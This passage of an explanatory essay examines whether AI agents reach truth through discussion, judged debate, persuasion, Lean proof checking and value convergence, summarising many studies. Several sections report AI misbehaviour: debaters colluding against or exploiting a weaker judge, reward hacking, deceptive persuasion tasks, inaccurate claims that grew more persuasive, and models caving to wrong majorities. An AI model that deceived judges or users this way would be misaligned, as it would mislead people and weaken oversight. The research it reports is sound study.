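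Several features of El and colleagues' experiment may have made discussion look more useful than it did in Batra and colleagues' debates. The agents had to answer each problem without working through it, so the messages may have supplied reasoning that the agents could have done themselves. The experiment had no control group that thought alone. El and colleagues also chose problems on which the agents were unsure, which left more room for improvement.

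Discussion also moved political opinions, even though the questions had no correct answer. With three of the four models, communities drifted to the right over eight rounds. The share with a right-leaning majority rose from 75% to 96% with Gemma, from 52% to 67% with Qwen, and from 30% to 37% with GPT-4o-mini, but hardly changed with Llama. These figures come from only twelve statements, so they may not apply to politics more widely. Llama's communities tended to drift towards one of the two answer labels, whatever it stood for, and the share favouring the other label fell from 39% to 16%.

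If a city's advisers leaned the same way on how much future residents count, discussion could bring them to the same discount rate without any evidence for it. The council could check a mathematical answer they agreed on, but it could not check the rate this way. Running the discussion again might also give a different result. El and colleagues ran each community four times with the same agents and question, and the runs often ended differently.

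El and colleagues also tested a community of 64 agents, half running the frontier model GPT-5.6-sol and half running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their equation predicted the agents' next opinions with about 80% accuracy, on a measure where predicting that no agent would change its opinion would score 50%. Frontier models may therefore follow similar rules when they influence one another. But the researchers do not report whether this community became more accurate or drifted politically.

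### What stronger models do differently

A wrong majority is a good test of whether capability helps, because an agent has to trust its own reasoning over the number of agents against it. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used logic puzzles whose characters are knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, or spies, who may do either. Teams of agents had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. The agents first proposed a complete solution, then discussed the characters one at a time and revised their answers.

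Debate appeared to help a great deal. The share of puzzles solved rose from 17% to 69% with four characters and from 3% to 36% with eight. However, Wu and colleagues did not compare the debating agents with agents that thought alone for as long. The discussion also divided each puzzle into smaller steps, which might have helped a single agent just as much. A stronger model could break ties when the team disagreed, but this doesn't explain why the individual agents' answers also improved. Like the card puzzle that groups of students solved well, these puzzles have answers that anyone can check once they see the reasoning.

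Stronger models were better at leaving a wrong majority, though even the best usually stayed wrong. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash that began a discussion in a wrong majority ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time, compared with 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of its teams. These reversals were rare, but no other kind of change improved a team's final accuracy more.

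Early disagreement also helped. Teams that began without a clear majority ended up identifying more roles correctly, by about 8.5 percentage points after controlling for other factors. Teams that mixed different strong models did slightly better than teams made up of copies of one. Changing the order or length of the discussion did little for teams of weak models.

Wu and colleagues had another model grade the agents' arguments. Agents that followed the highly rated arguments were right more than 90% of the time, while most of those that didn't were right less than 55% of the time. This suggests that agents benefit from recognising a sound argument. But a capable grader is more likely to rate an argument as sound when it supports the right answer, so the result is partly circular.

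Larger models do not always resist pressure better. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had an agent answer a factual question correctly, then showed it three scripted agents that all gave the same wrong answer. When asked again, agents running the small Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of the questions, and agents running the larger Qwen3.6-27B gave in on 39%. Gemma gave in on 25% and Llama on 90%. Each model was tested only on questions it could answer, so the sets of questions differed.

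The small Qwen model's resistance depended on seeing its own earlier answer. When Ni and Zou hid that answer, the model gave in on 89% of the questions instead of 8%. The larger Qwen model's rate rose from 39% to 73%. Favouring one's own previous answer is a bias, but here it protected the Qwen models from a wrong majority. Llama, however, gave in less often when its earlier answer was hidden.

Stronger models may also disagree about different things than weaker models do. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Davidson, Fourney and colleagues tested 32 models on mazes, alone and in pairs. Each model in a pair could see only about half of the maze, and both had to agree on every move. Most models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than alone.

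Pairs running the same model were less likely to have a conflict, with odds 0.60 times those of mixed pairs. If a mixed pair had a 50% chance of conflict, a comparable pair of copies would have a 37.5% chance. The weakest models disagreed least. Models of medium strength were the most likely to dispute facts, such as whether a square was a wall, while the strongest had more disputes about strategy or how to describe the maze. So greater capability did not simply reduce disagreement. Some of these disputes may have been useful. In one exchange, Grok 3 Mini found that its partner's account of the maze didn't match its own and went over the map with the partner, which then admitted its mistake.

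Disputes about terms can also hinder capable models. Two copies of Grok 3 got confused because one gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row. OpenAI's model o3 avoided such problems with copies of itself by setting out a clear system in its first message. But when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its less careful approach. On a scale where 1 means reaching the exit, the pair scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

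Most of these models are small or more than a year old, so the results may not hold for today's strongest models. Mythos 5's success in Anthropic's experiment with job candidates suggests that newer models pool facts better, but that experiment had no control condition to show what the agents gained from arguing.

### Giving in without being persuaded

An agent that joins the majority may have changed only its stated answer. Ni and Zou looked for evidence of this inside the models, using questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify Spain before it can answer Madrid. The scripted agents might all answer Rome without mentioning Spain.

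Ni and Zou translated each model's internal activity into the words it was closest to producing, then checked whether the unstated step was still among the top 100 when the agent gave the majority's answer. In Qwen3.5-4B agents that had given in, the step appeared there 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated place did. The difference was 22 points with the larger Qwen model, 24 with Gemma and 3 with Llama, though Llama's rose to 25 when its earlier answer was hidden.

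Ni and Zou do not conclude from this that the agents still believed their first answer, because a model may work out the intermediate step automatically whenever it reads the question. But in the two Qwen models, the step could still affect the answer. When Ni and Zou artificially strengthened it, the smaller model returned to its original answer in 41% of tests, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated place. The figures for the larger model were 19% and 9%. Gemma and Llama showed no such effect.

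Ni and Zou also let agents debate freely and compared the answers the agents stated with the answers that ranked highest inside the models. After the first round of discussion, a vote based on the internal answers was no more accurate than a vote based on the stated answers with any of the four models. The agents may have agreed less internally than their stated answers suggested, but their hidden disagreement was not a reliable guide to the truth.

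Agents also move towards agreement on questions of taste and judgement, even when their instructions put them on opposite sides. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, gave two copies of a model opposing personas and had them discuss a choice for ten rounds. The topics included managers' decisions and questions from international surveys. The analysis covered only pairs that initially disagreed, and agreement generally became more common as they talked.

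A simple rule described the average pattern fairly well. In each round, a pair that disagrees has a fixed probability b of coming to agree, and a pair that agrees has a fixed probability a of disagreeing again. If this continues long enough, the share of pairs in agreement approaches

b / (a + b)

If b were 15% and a were 5%, for example, the share would reach about 67% after ten rounds and continue toward 75%. The rule does not show which side is right or has the better arguments.

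Simhi and colleagues then compared agents that had just changed sides with agents that had agreed from the beginning. On average, the internal activity of the two groups differed at first and became more similar over later rounds. Agents also used more hedging phrases after changing sides. They may have conceded before they were fully persuaded. A simpler explanation is that the conversation still contained all their earlier arguments for the other side, which could have affected their internal activity whether or not they had been persuaded.

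The personas were also only instructions to a model that had no stake in the outcome. Both agents may have gradually dropped their roles and returned to the view their shared model would have given without a persona. The flood advisers might do the same after a long discussion, leaving both the riverside owners and the taxpayers without an adviser arguing for them.

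## Does the truer argument win before a judge?

When two advisers can't agree, someone else often has to decide, usually someone who knows less than either of them. A jury may hear rival experts on the cause of a fire, or a mayor with no training in hydrology may read two conflicting reports on the river. But if capable advisers are good at exposing each other's errors, the mayor might reach the right answer even without being able to work it out alone.

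In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using judged debates to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Two copies of an AI system each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Developers would train the system on the judge's decisions, much as programs have learned Go by playing against themselves.

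The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater does best by telling the truth, since any lie gives the opponent something to expose. Irving and colleagues did not claim to have shown that this is true with human judges.

### How a short debate can settle a long question

Suppose one adviser tells a mayor that a flood would damage 9,000 of the city's 64,000 houses, and a second adviser says this is wrong. The mayor can't inspect every house, but can ask the first adviser for separate figures for the northern and southern halves of the city, which must add up to 9,000. If the total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong too, and the second adviser points to it. The first adviser then has to divide that half of the city in two, and so on. After 16 divisions they are arguing about a single house, which the mayor can visit.

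Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. They also prove that when two debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only simple steps can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. With only one adviser, the judge could settle only questions whose answers come with a proof short enough to check.

The method fails if the opponent can't find the wrong half. A dishonest adviser might build an argument so complicated that neither side can locate the flaw, and an honest opponent would know the conclusion was false without being able to say why. The 2018 proof avoids this problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes forms of debate in which the honest side has the advantage even if its computing time is limited and its opponent's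 is not. These work only for questions that the debaters can break down in a suitable way.

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, one debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, but could not alter them. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance.

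Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so a debater who knew that a digit was a 5 couldn't show the judge the blank space where an 8 would have had ink. Irving and colleagues think this rule probably explains the pattern. A truthful debater can therefore lose when the rules exclude the evidence that would prove the point.

They also worried that human judges tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and that a debate follows one line of argument to its end, whereas many judgements require weighing several together. They acknowledged that training a very capable AI system to be convincing sounds dangerous.

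### Whether persuasion outgrows the judge

Exposing an opponent's lie helps a debater only if the judge recognises the exposure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether people could judge accurately if the debaters were better than the judges at persuasion and deception. More capable debaters should be better both at making false claims attractive and at making corrections clear. If the first skill grows faster, the judge will make more mistakes as debaters improve. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* raises a different problem, that sufficiently capable debaters would probably collude against the judge.

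*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that even a perfectly rational judge can be manipulated when nobody can lie. In the paper's example, a prosecutor must report everything an investigation finds but can choose what to investigate. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows this and exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

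Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. Without an investigation the judge would acquit them all, because 30% is below the threshold. An investigation that always revealed the truth would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor can do better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people, so by Bayes' rule the probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is

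(1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%.

That is just enough, and the judge convicts all 60. The remaining 40 are certainly innocent and go free.

The judge has reasoned perfectly. Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's estimates of the probability of guilt average out to the original 30%, and they do, since the estimate is 50% in 60% of cases and zero in the rest. But the investigation has not made the verdicts more accurate. The judge is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if there had been no investigation and everyone had gone free.

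A stricter standard would help this judge, but more intelligence would not. If the judge convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor could get at most 33 convictions per 100 defendants, of which 30 would be correct.

### What a rival advocate changes

Now suppose a defence lawyer can commission a separate investigation, and chooses a test that identifies one guilty person in ten and never points to an innocent one. Of the 60 people the prosecutor has incriminated, the test identifies three. The other 57 are 27 guilty people and 30 innocent ones, so each now has a 47% chance of being guilty. The judge acquits all 57, and convictions fall from 60 to three.

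The prosecutor would have done better to reveal the whole truth, which guarantees 30 convictions whatever the defence does. The defence can guarantee 70 acquittals in the same way. Since these add up to 100, neither side can expect more than its guaranteed number if the other chooses well.

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) proves a more general result about advocates who want opposite things and choose their investigations independently. If there are only two possibilities, such as guilt and innocence, the judge always learns the truth once neither side can gain by changing its investigation. With more possibilities, this also holds for most opposed preferences.

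This result is encouraging for judged debate, but it depends on each advocate being able to prove the truth alone. Ravindran and Cui find that if the advocates can choose from only a few kinds of investigation, adding a rival can leave the judge with less information. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) also concludes that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general. Neither of the city's advisers can commission a study that would show for certain how dangerous the river is, so the mayor can't count on their rivalry to bring out the truth.

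Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as the theory predicts. In an experiment also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that a single sender used noisy signals and that receivers followed them. When two competing senders took turns, they revealed more in total.

Language models can also take the prosecutor's role. In Cheng and You's *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), models tried to change the opinion of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 changed its opinion more and were better at adapting what they revealed. But after training on the task, a model with only 3 billion parameters became about as persuasive as much larger ones. A persuader therefore doesn't have to be generally capable, and a capable judge could face a less capable model that had specialised in persuasion.

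### Experiments with debating models

Early experiments with language models gave conflicting results. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes a 2022 study in which people answered difficult multiple-choice questions after reading AI-written arguments for different answers. They did no better than people who had not read the arguments.

Two studies in 2024 were more encouraging. In Anthropic's, two models debated questions about a story that the judge, a weaker model, could not read. When the debaters had learned to be persuasive, the judge answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 54% without a debate. Google DeepMind then tried a wider range of questions, and Quanta reports that debate improved accuracy on all of them.

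*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the DeepMind study less favourably, reporting that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. This helps explain the Anthropic result, since those judges knew almost nothing about the story and the debaters could tell them what was in it. A mayor who has the same records as the advisers but understands them less well needs help interpreting the records, rather than learning what is in them.

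Carro and colleagues tested this harder case. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false in each pair, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (life built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Participants chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

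For comparison, other participants questioned a single adviser, also Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Several AI models judged debates as well. The table shows how often some of these judges chose the true statement:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
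| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate made people more accurate, while the single adviser made them only more confident, as one would expect from an adviser that is equally persuasive on either side. The study gives some support to Irving and colleagues' central claim, because the two debaters were copies of one model with equal time, and people moved toward the true statement.

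But the group gained less than the figures suggest. The study collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, but only about 90 people took part in the one that produced the main result. A final accuracy of 57.6% in a group of that size could be luck, since guessing would give 50%. The group also happened to start well below 50%, so some of its improvement may have come from answering a second time. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between this group and the single-adviser group could also be chance.

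Combining judges' answers raised accuracy further. When Carro and colleagues counted several people's answers as votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing to accuracy. Confidence also helped predict whether an individual's answer was right. In the experiments where people judged debates alone or in groups, 61% of all answers after the debate were right, compared with 74% of answers given with at least 75 out of 100 confidence.

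Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were clearly more than chance. Most of these models probably knew the facts already, so the debaters could teach them little but could easily mislead them. Carro and colleagues therefore also told some judges to start from a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret, because a judge that kept the false belief may have been following its instructions.

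Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are more capable than the judge, but not so much more that the judge can't assess their arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in capability, and Gemma too far below them. People are hard to place on this scale, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of the gap between judge and debaters.

The debaters also had to argue for the statements they were given. In the original proposal, both debaters may choose the same answer, and training should teach them that honesty wins. Carro and colleagues cite recent studies that do train models through debate. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers want. In another, training debaters with a weaker AI as the judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit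 the judge's weaknesses.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Most studies of AI persuasion have no opposing debater, which makes them closer to Carro and colleagues' single adviser and to the way many people use chatbots. In the largest, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade them of a position chosen in advance. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

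Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect. Post-training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training moved people by 11.8 and 8.6 points, a bigger difference than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

They also trained a second model to pick each reply from at least 12 candidates, choosing the one it predicted would persuade the participant most. This raised the persuasive effect of the small model Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

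The most persuasive strategy was to offer a lot of facts and evidence. Telling models to do this raised their average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. With this instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

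This counts against the idea that people reject whatever conflicts with their politics. The participants seem to have responded to evidence, as judged debate requires. But they also responded to claims that only looked like evidence, and few people can check 25 claims in nine minutes. An opponent could check some of them, though in a short debate it would have to choose which to challenge. The study included no opponent, so it doesn't show that false claims would have won against one.

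More recent models can outperform professional campaigns. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report two experiments run in 2025 with 19,145 participants across both. In the first, conversations with four models increased support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video increased it by 13.5. The models' arguments against a higher minimum wage had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement tested in an earlier study.

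The comparison favours the models, because the video lasted a minute at most, while a typical participant read about 600 words from the chatbot and wrote replies. But a campaign can't hold such a conversation through a television, so the advantage is real even if it comes partly from the format. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Asking for facts and evidence did not make every model more persuasive; it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

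Researchers have also had trouble measuring persuasiveness as a general ability. In October 2026, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, applied nine published automated tests to the same fifteen models. The tasks included persuading a simulated person to eat less meat, playing a con artist who asks for donations, and getting another model to say a codeword without noticing. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean that two tests ranked the models identically. (This leaves out one test that gave unreliable scores.)

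Part of the disagreement between the tests came from models that refused some tasks. The tests scored a refusal as a failed attempt, so a model that refused to deceive anyone looked like a poor persuader. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that refusals reduced the agreement between the tests by about a quarter. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a judge would be safe, because further training or different instructions might make the model refuse less often.

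General capability predicted success on most tests of honest argument but not on most tests of manipulation. If this holds more widely, greater capability may mainly improve the kind of persuasion a judge should want. But the finding rests on eight tests with simulated listeners, and capable models often refused the manipulative tasks, which would hide any skill they had at manipulation.

### When a check replaces the judge

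A mechanical check can settle some disputes, so they don't need a judge who can resist persuasion. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and at about 17 million lines is too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker on the proof and declared "full confidence" in it the next day.

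Irving and colleagues had worried about a case like this, a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics the judge has never seen. They proposed that one debater name the first faulty line and that the two then argue about it until the judge can follow the step. Lean makes that argument unnecessary because its kernel, a small program at the centre of the system, checks every line. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and what the proof has already established, so Claude's skill at persuasion made no difference to the result.

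Lean can have bugs, but programmers have written several versions of its kernel in different languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. According to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*, one independent checker validated almost 1.5 million declarations in the proof without finding an error. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran their own checks, which also supported the proof.

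A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still had to judge whether that statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts from the Lean community compared the two and found that they matched. Their comparison was much easier than reading the proof, and any error in it would also be a specific one that other experts could point to.

Such checks let people rely on the work of someone they have no reason to trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) quotes Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, who thinks mathematicians value Lean most for letting them work with people they have never met. The parties only have to accept the axioms and the wording of the claim. They don't have to be honest or respect each other's judgement, as they would to learn from each other's opinions.

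Few disputes meet those conditions. Lean could confirm that a flood forecast follows from the engineers' assumptions, but not that the gauge on the quay works. It also didn't end every argument about the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, continued to list it as unsolved because it requires more than a computer check to recognize a solution. The mathematician James Maynard pointed out that proving a theorem is different from explaining why it is true, and that somebody still has to find the essential ideas among the 17 million lines.

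Mathematicians had been arguing for months about who deserves credit for such work. Qi Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes subtracting from a person's contribution everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the person did it by hand. This leaves the choice of problem, new concepts, a decisive observation and responsibility for the result. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, would rather the profession gave up its "ownership culture" of priority and publication records and valued people for understanding and explaining mathematics.

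Mathematicians who accept every line of the proof can still disagree about how much it is worth, partly because they disagree about what mathematics is for. András Juhász of the University of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. He opposes keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Others think the purpose is for people to develop their own understanding slowly, and that a proof nobody can read does little to help. Ten days after Alpöge's announcement, Christina Pagel (2026) published *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, an essay she presented as a record of her own existential crisis.

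## Do values converge as reasoning improves?

The flood advisers could agree on every fact about the river and still give opposite advice. One might discount future harm at 1% a year and the other at 5%, partly because they disagree about how much people born later matter. Cleverer advisers could reason their way to agreement on this only if there is a right answer, or if careful thought tends to lead people to the same answer even without one.

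Some moral disputes would shrink if people knew more of the facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Better reasoners should also notice more of the contradictions in their own principles. It is much less clear how much disagreement would remain.

### Reasons to expect convergence

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, able people could discover these truths independently, much as mathematicians do. Derek Parfit defended a hopeful version of this view in *On What Matters* (2011). He argued that the best versions of three moral theories support the same principles. Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally will, contractualists ask which nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists ask which rules would make things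 go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit compared the theories' defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. He also expected that people who knew the relevant facts, reflected carefully and were free of distorting influences would reach similar moral beliefs.

Parfit had to revise the theories to make them agree, and many of their defenders reject the revisions. Even a shared theory might leave the flood advisers still disagreeing, because they would have to decide what counts as things going "best". Parfit thought that when a harm occurs is no reason to care less about it, but other able people know his arguments and disagree.

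In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) looked for a goal that developers could safely give a powerful AI. His proposal relies on convergence but doesn't assume moral realism. LessWrong's page of the same name explains that the AI would predict what humanity as a whole would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be, and would look for the desires that converge.

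How much such an AI could do would depend on how many desires converged. Yudkowsky's formula also includes the condition that people had "grown up farther together". People who grow up together come to share values partly by imitation, so some of the convergence would come from that condition rather than from better thinking.

### Goals that reasoning may leave alone

Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume hold that reasoning can show people how to get what they want, but can't by itself establish what they should want. An adviser who doesn't care about the people who will be alive in fifty years may have every fact right and make no error of logic. On this view, more intelligence would make the adviser better at serving people alive today but no more concerned about future people.

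Parfit replied with the case of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will hurt just as much when it comes. Most people think he is irrational, which suggests that desires themselves can be irrational. A Humean can answer that he is merely very odd. Even if Parfit is right, ruling out a pattern this strange does not settle the choice between 1% and 5%.

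In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made a related claim about machines, called the orthogonality thesis. It holds, with some caveats, that how intelligent a machine is places almost no limit on what its ultimate goal could be. A machine might be intelligent enough to design spacecraft but care only about collecting stamps. The thesis is compatible with moral realism, because the machine could know that its project was wrong and continue anyway.

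One objection is that intelligence and values have never been separate in living things. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that they evolved together because both serve survival and growth, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. This is a fair point about animals, but developers can reward an AI for almost anything, including things that don't help it survive.

Bostrom's thesis, however, describes which minds are possible and does not predict which ones people will build. It would still be true even if every AI model in use had much the same values.

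### What full convergence would take

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, makes the most detailed recent case against relying on convergence. They assume that only a narrow range of possible futures would achieve most of the value the future could have. They then ask whether people with power would find that range, given good conditions for reflection. For that to happen, most of them would have to converge on the correct view and act on it.

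Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument depends on people who want to do whatever is best and will change course when they find out what it is. This motive is unusual. Someone who fights poverty out of concern for the poor might carry on even after learning that something else mattered more.

People already agree on a good deal, such as the value of health and wealth, but the essay treats this as weak evidence. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so a person who thinks only pleasure matters and a person who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a new hospital. With much better technology, the first might want to turn lives into something like continuous bliss with hardly any preferences left in them, and the second would be appalled. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. If two people set out from the same spot and each walks ten metres, they will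 still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. (A moral realist would object that this comparison assumes nothing is drawing the walkers to the same place.)

Moorhouse and MacAskill take little reassurance from past moral progress either. People judge it by modern values, so history is bound to look as if it was moving toward those values. Much of the progress also came from mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, which the roughly 200 million chickens people kill each day cannot do.

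Superintelligent advisers would make far more reflection possible, but people might use them as politicians use advisers now, choosing ones who share their outlook and asking only how to put it into practice. Many people would also refuse to follow a wiser version of themselves. For example, most people buying a birthday present for a partner would still buy it even if they suspected that countless years of ethical reflection would convince them the money should go to strangers.

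The essay then argues that convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs, but those beliefs would probably seem alien to them. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong always gives someone a motive to avoid it. If it does, people may prefer not to find out what is wrong, which could explain why many dislike being lectured about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they may find out and do nothing, like those who agree that they ought to give more but never do.

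If moral realism is false, morality is closer to what people already want, but people want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill point to "free parameters", questions that anyone with a moral view must answer but that no facts about the world settle. Two people who agree that only pleasure matters must still decide which of a vast range of possible experiences is the most pleasant, including many that no human has had. Reflection also has free parameters. People differ in how much weight they give to first intuitions versus simple principles, and in how far they are willing to move from their current views.

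This is a strong argument against complete convergence, but most practical disputes require only rough agreement. People could disagree forever about the best possible experience and still agree that torture is wrong. The flood dispute may be an exception, because the discount rate depends partly on a free parameter, and a small change in that parameter can determine whether the barrier is worth building.

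Moorhouse and MacAskill find both broad convergence and almost no convergence more plausible than the common view that, after enough reflection, humans would converge with one another but AIs would not join them. Shared human preferences are too vague to pick out one detailed view. Anything strong enough to bring all humans to the same view would have to come from the arguments themselves or the nature of experience, and it would probably affect AIs too.

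### Trade between people who still disagree

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in a minority, perhaps a very small one, that reaches the right view, acts on it and trades with everyone else. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, while a few want as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. On a smaller scale, a person who hates litter and a person who cares about recycling can each agree to do what the other wants.

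Advanced AI could make such deals easier to find and enforce. It might also remove one reason to trade, since a deal like the flood advisers' bet works only if the two sides have different estimates.

Trade helps less when people always want more of the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two believers who each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have little to offer each other, and either could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist. This is a problem for optimism about trade, because extremely rich people would already have satisfied their ordinary wants and might care mostly about goals that have no limit.

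Threats could do more damage than failed trades. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Bob then either loses the resources or sees the animals suffer, and both are worse for him than if Alice had never existed. Technology that makes promises binding would make threats more credible too. If suffering counts for more than happiness, as some moral views hold, even a small share of the world's resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied this problem deeply, so their optimism about trade depends on how large the risk is, which nobody seems to have measured.

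In a summary of the essay, MacAskill adds that a majority might ban what a minority values most. His example is psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit although a hedonist might rank them among the best goods money can buy. His best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future will achieve 5% to 10% of its potential value on average. He raised this from an earlier estimate of under 1%, in large part because of the prospect of trade.

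One reader who questioned Moorhouse in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* found the argument too focused on reaching a single destination. The essay compares humanity to a crew sailing for a small island that it will probably miss. The reader would therefore rather think of society as the ship, and improve it so that it reliably drifts into better waters. This approach requires much less convergence, because people would have to agree only on which direction is better, which they often do, and not on the best possible future.

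Moorhouse accepts that some people have more reason for hope than others. Someone who mainly wants their own surroundings to be good, and nothing repugnant to happen elsewhere, could probably get that by trading. Another participant asked whether AIs might lack the moral sense a good adviser needs. Moorhouse sees no strong reason why AIs couldn't reason about morality as people do. But he thinks they might learn to tell people what they want to hear, because ethics lacks the plentiful undisputed right answers that make a skill easier to train.

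### Whether AI models are growing more alike in their values

Three studies of language models appear to point in different directions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They used these choices to work out how much each model valued each of 500 outcomes. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had models rate how wrong various acts were, such as copying in an exam or joking with competitors about an employer's bad year. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave models dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another.

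| | Models | Compared with | As models become larger or more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
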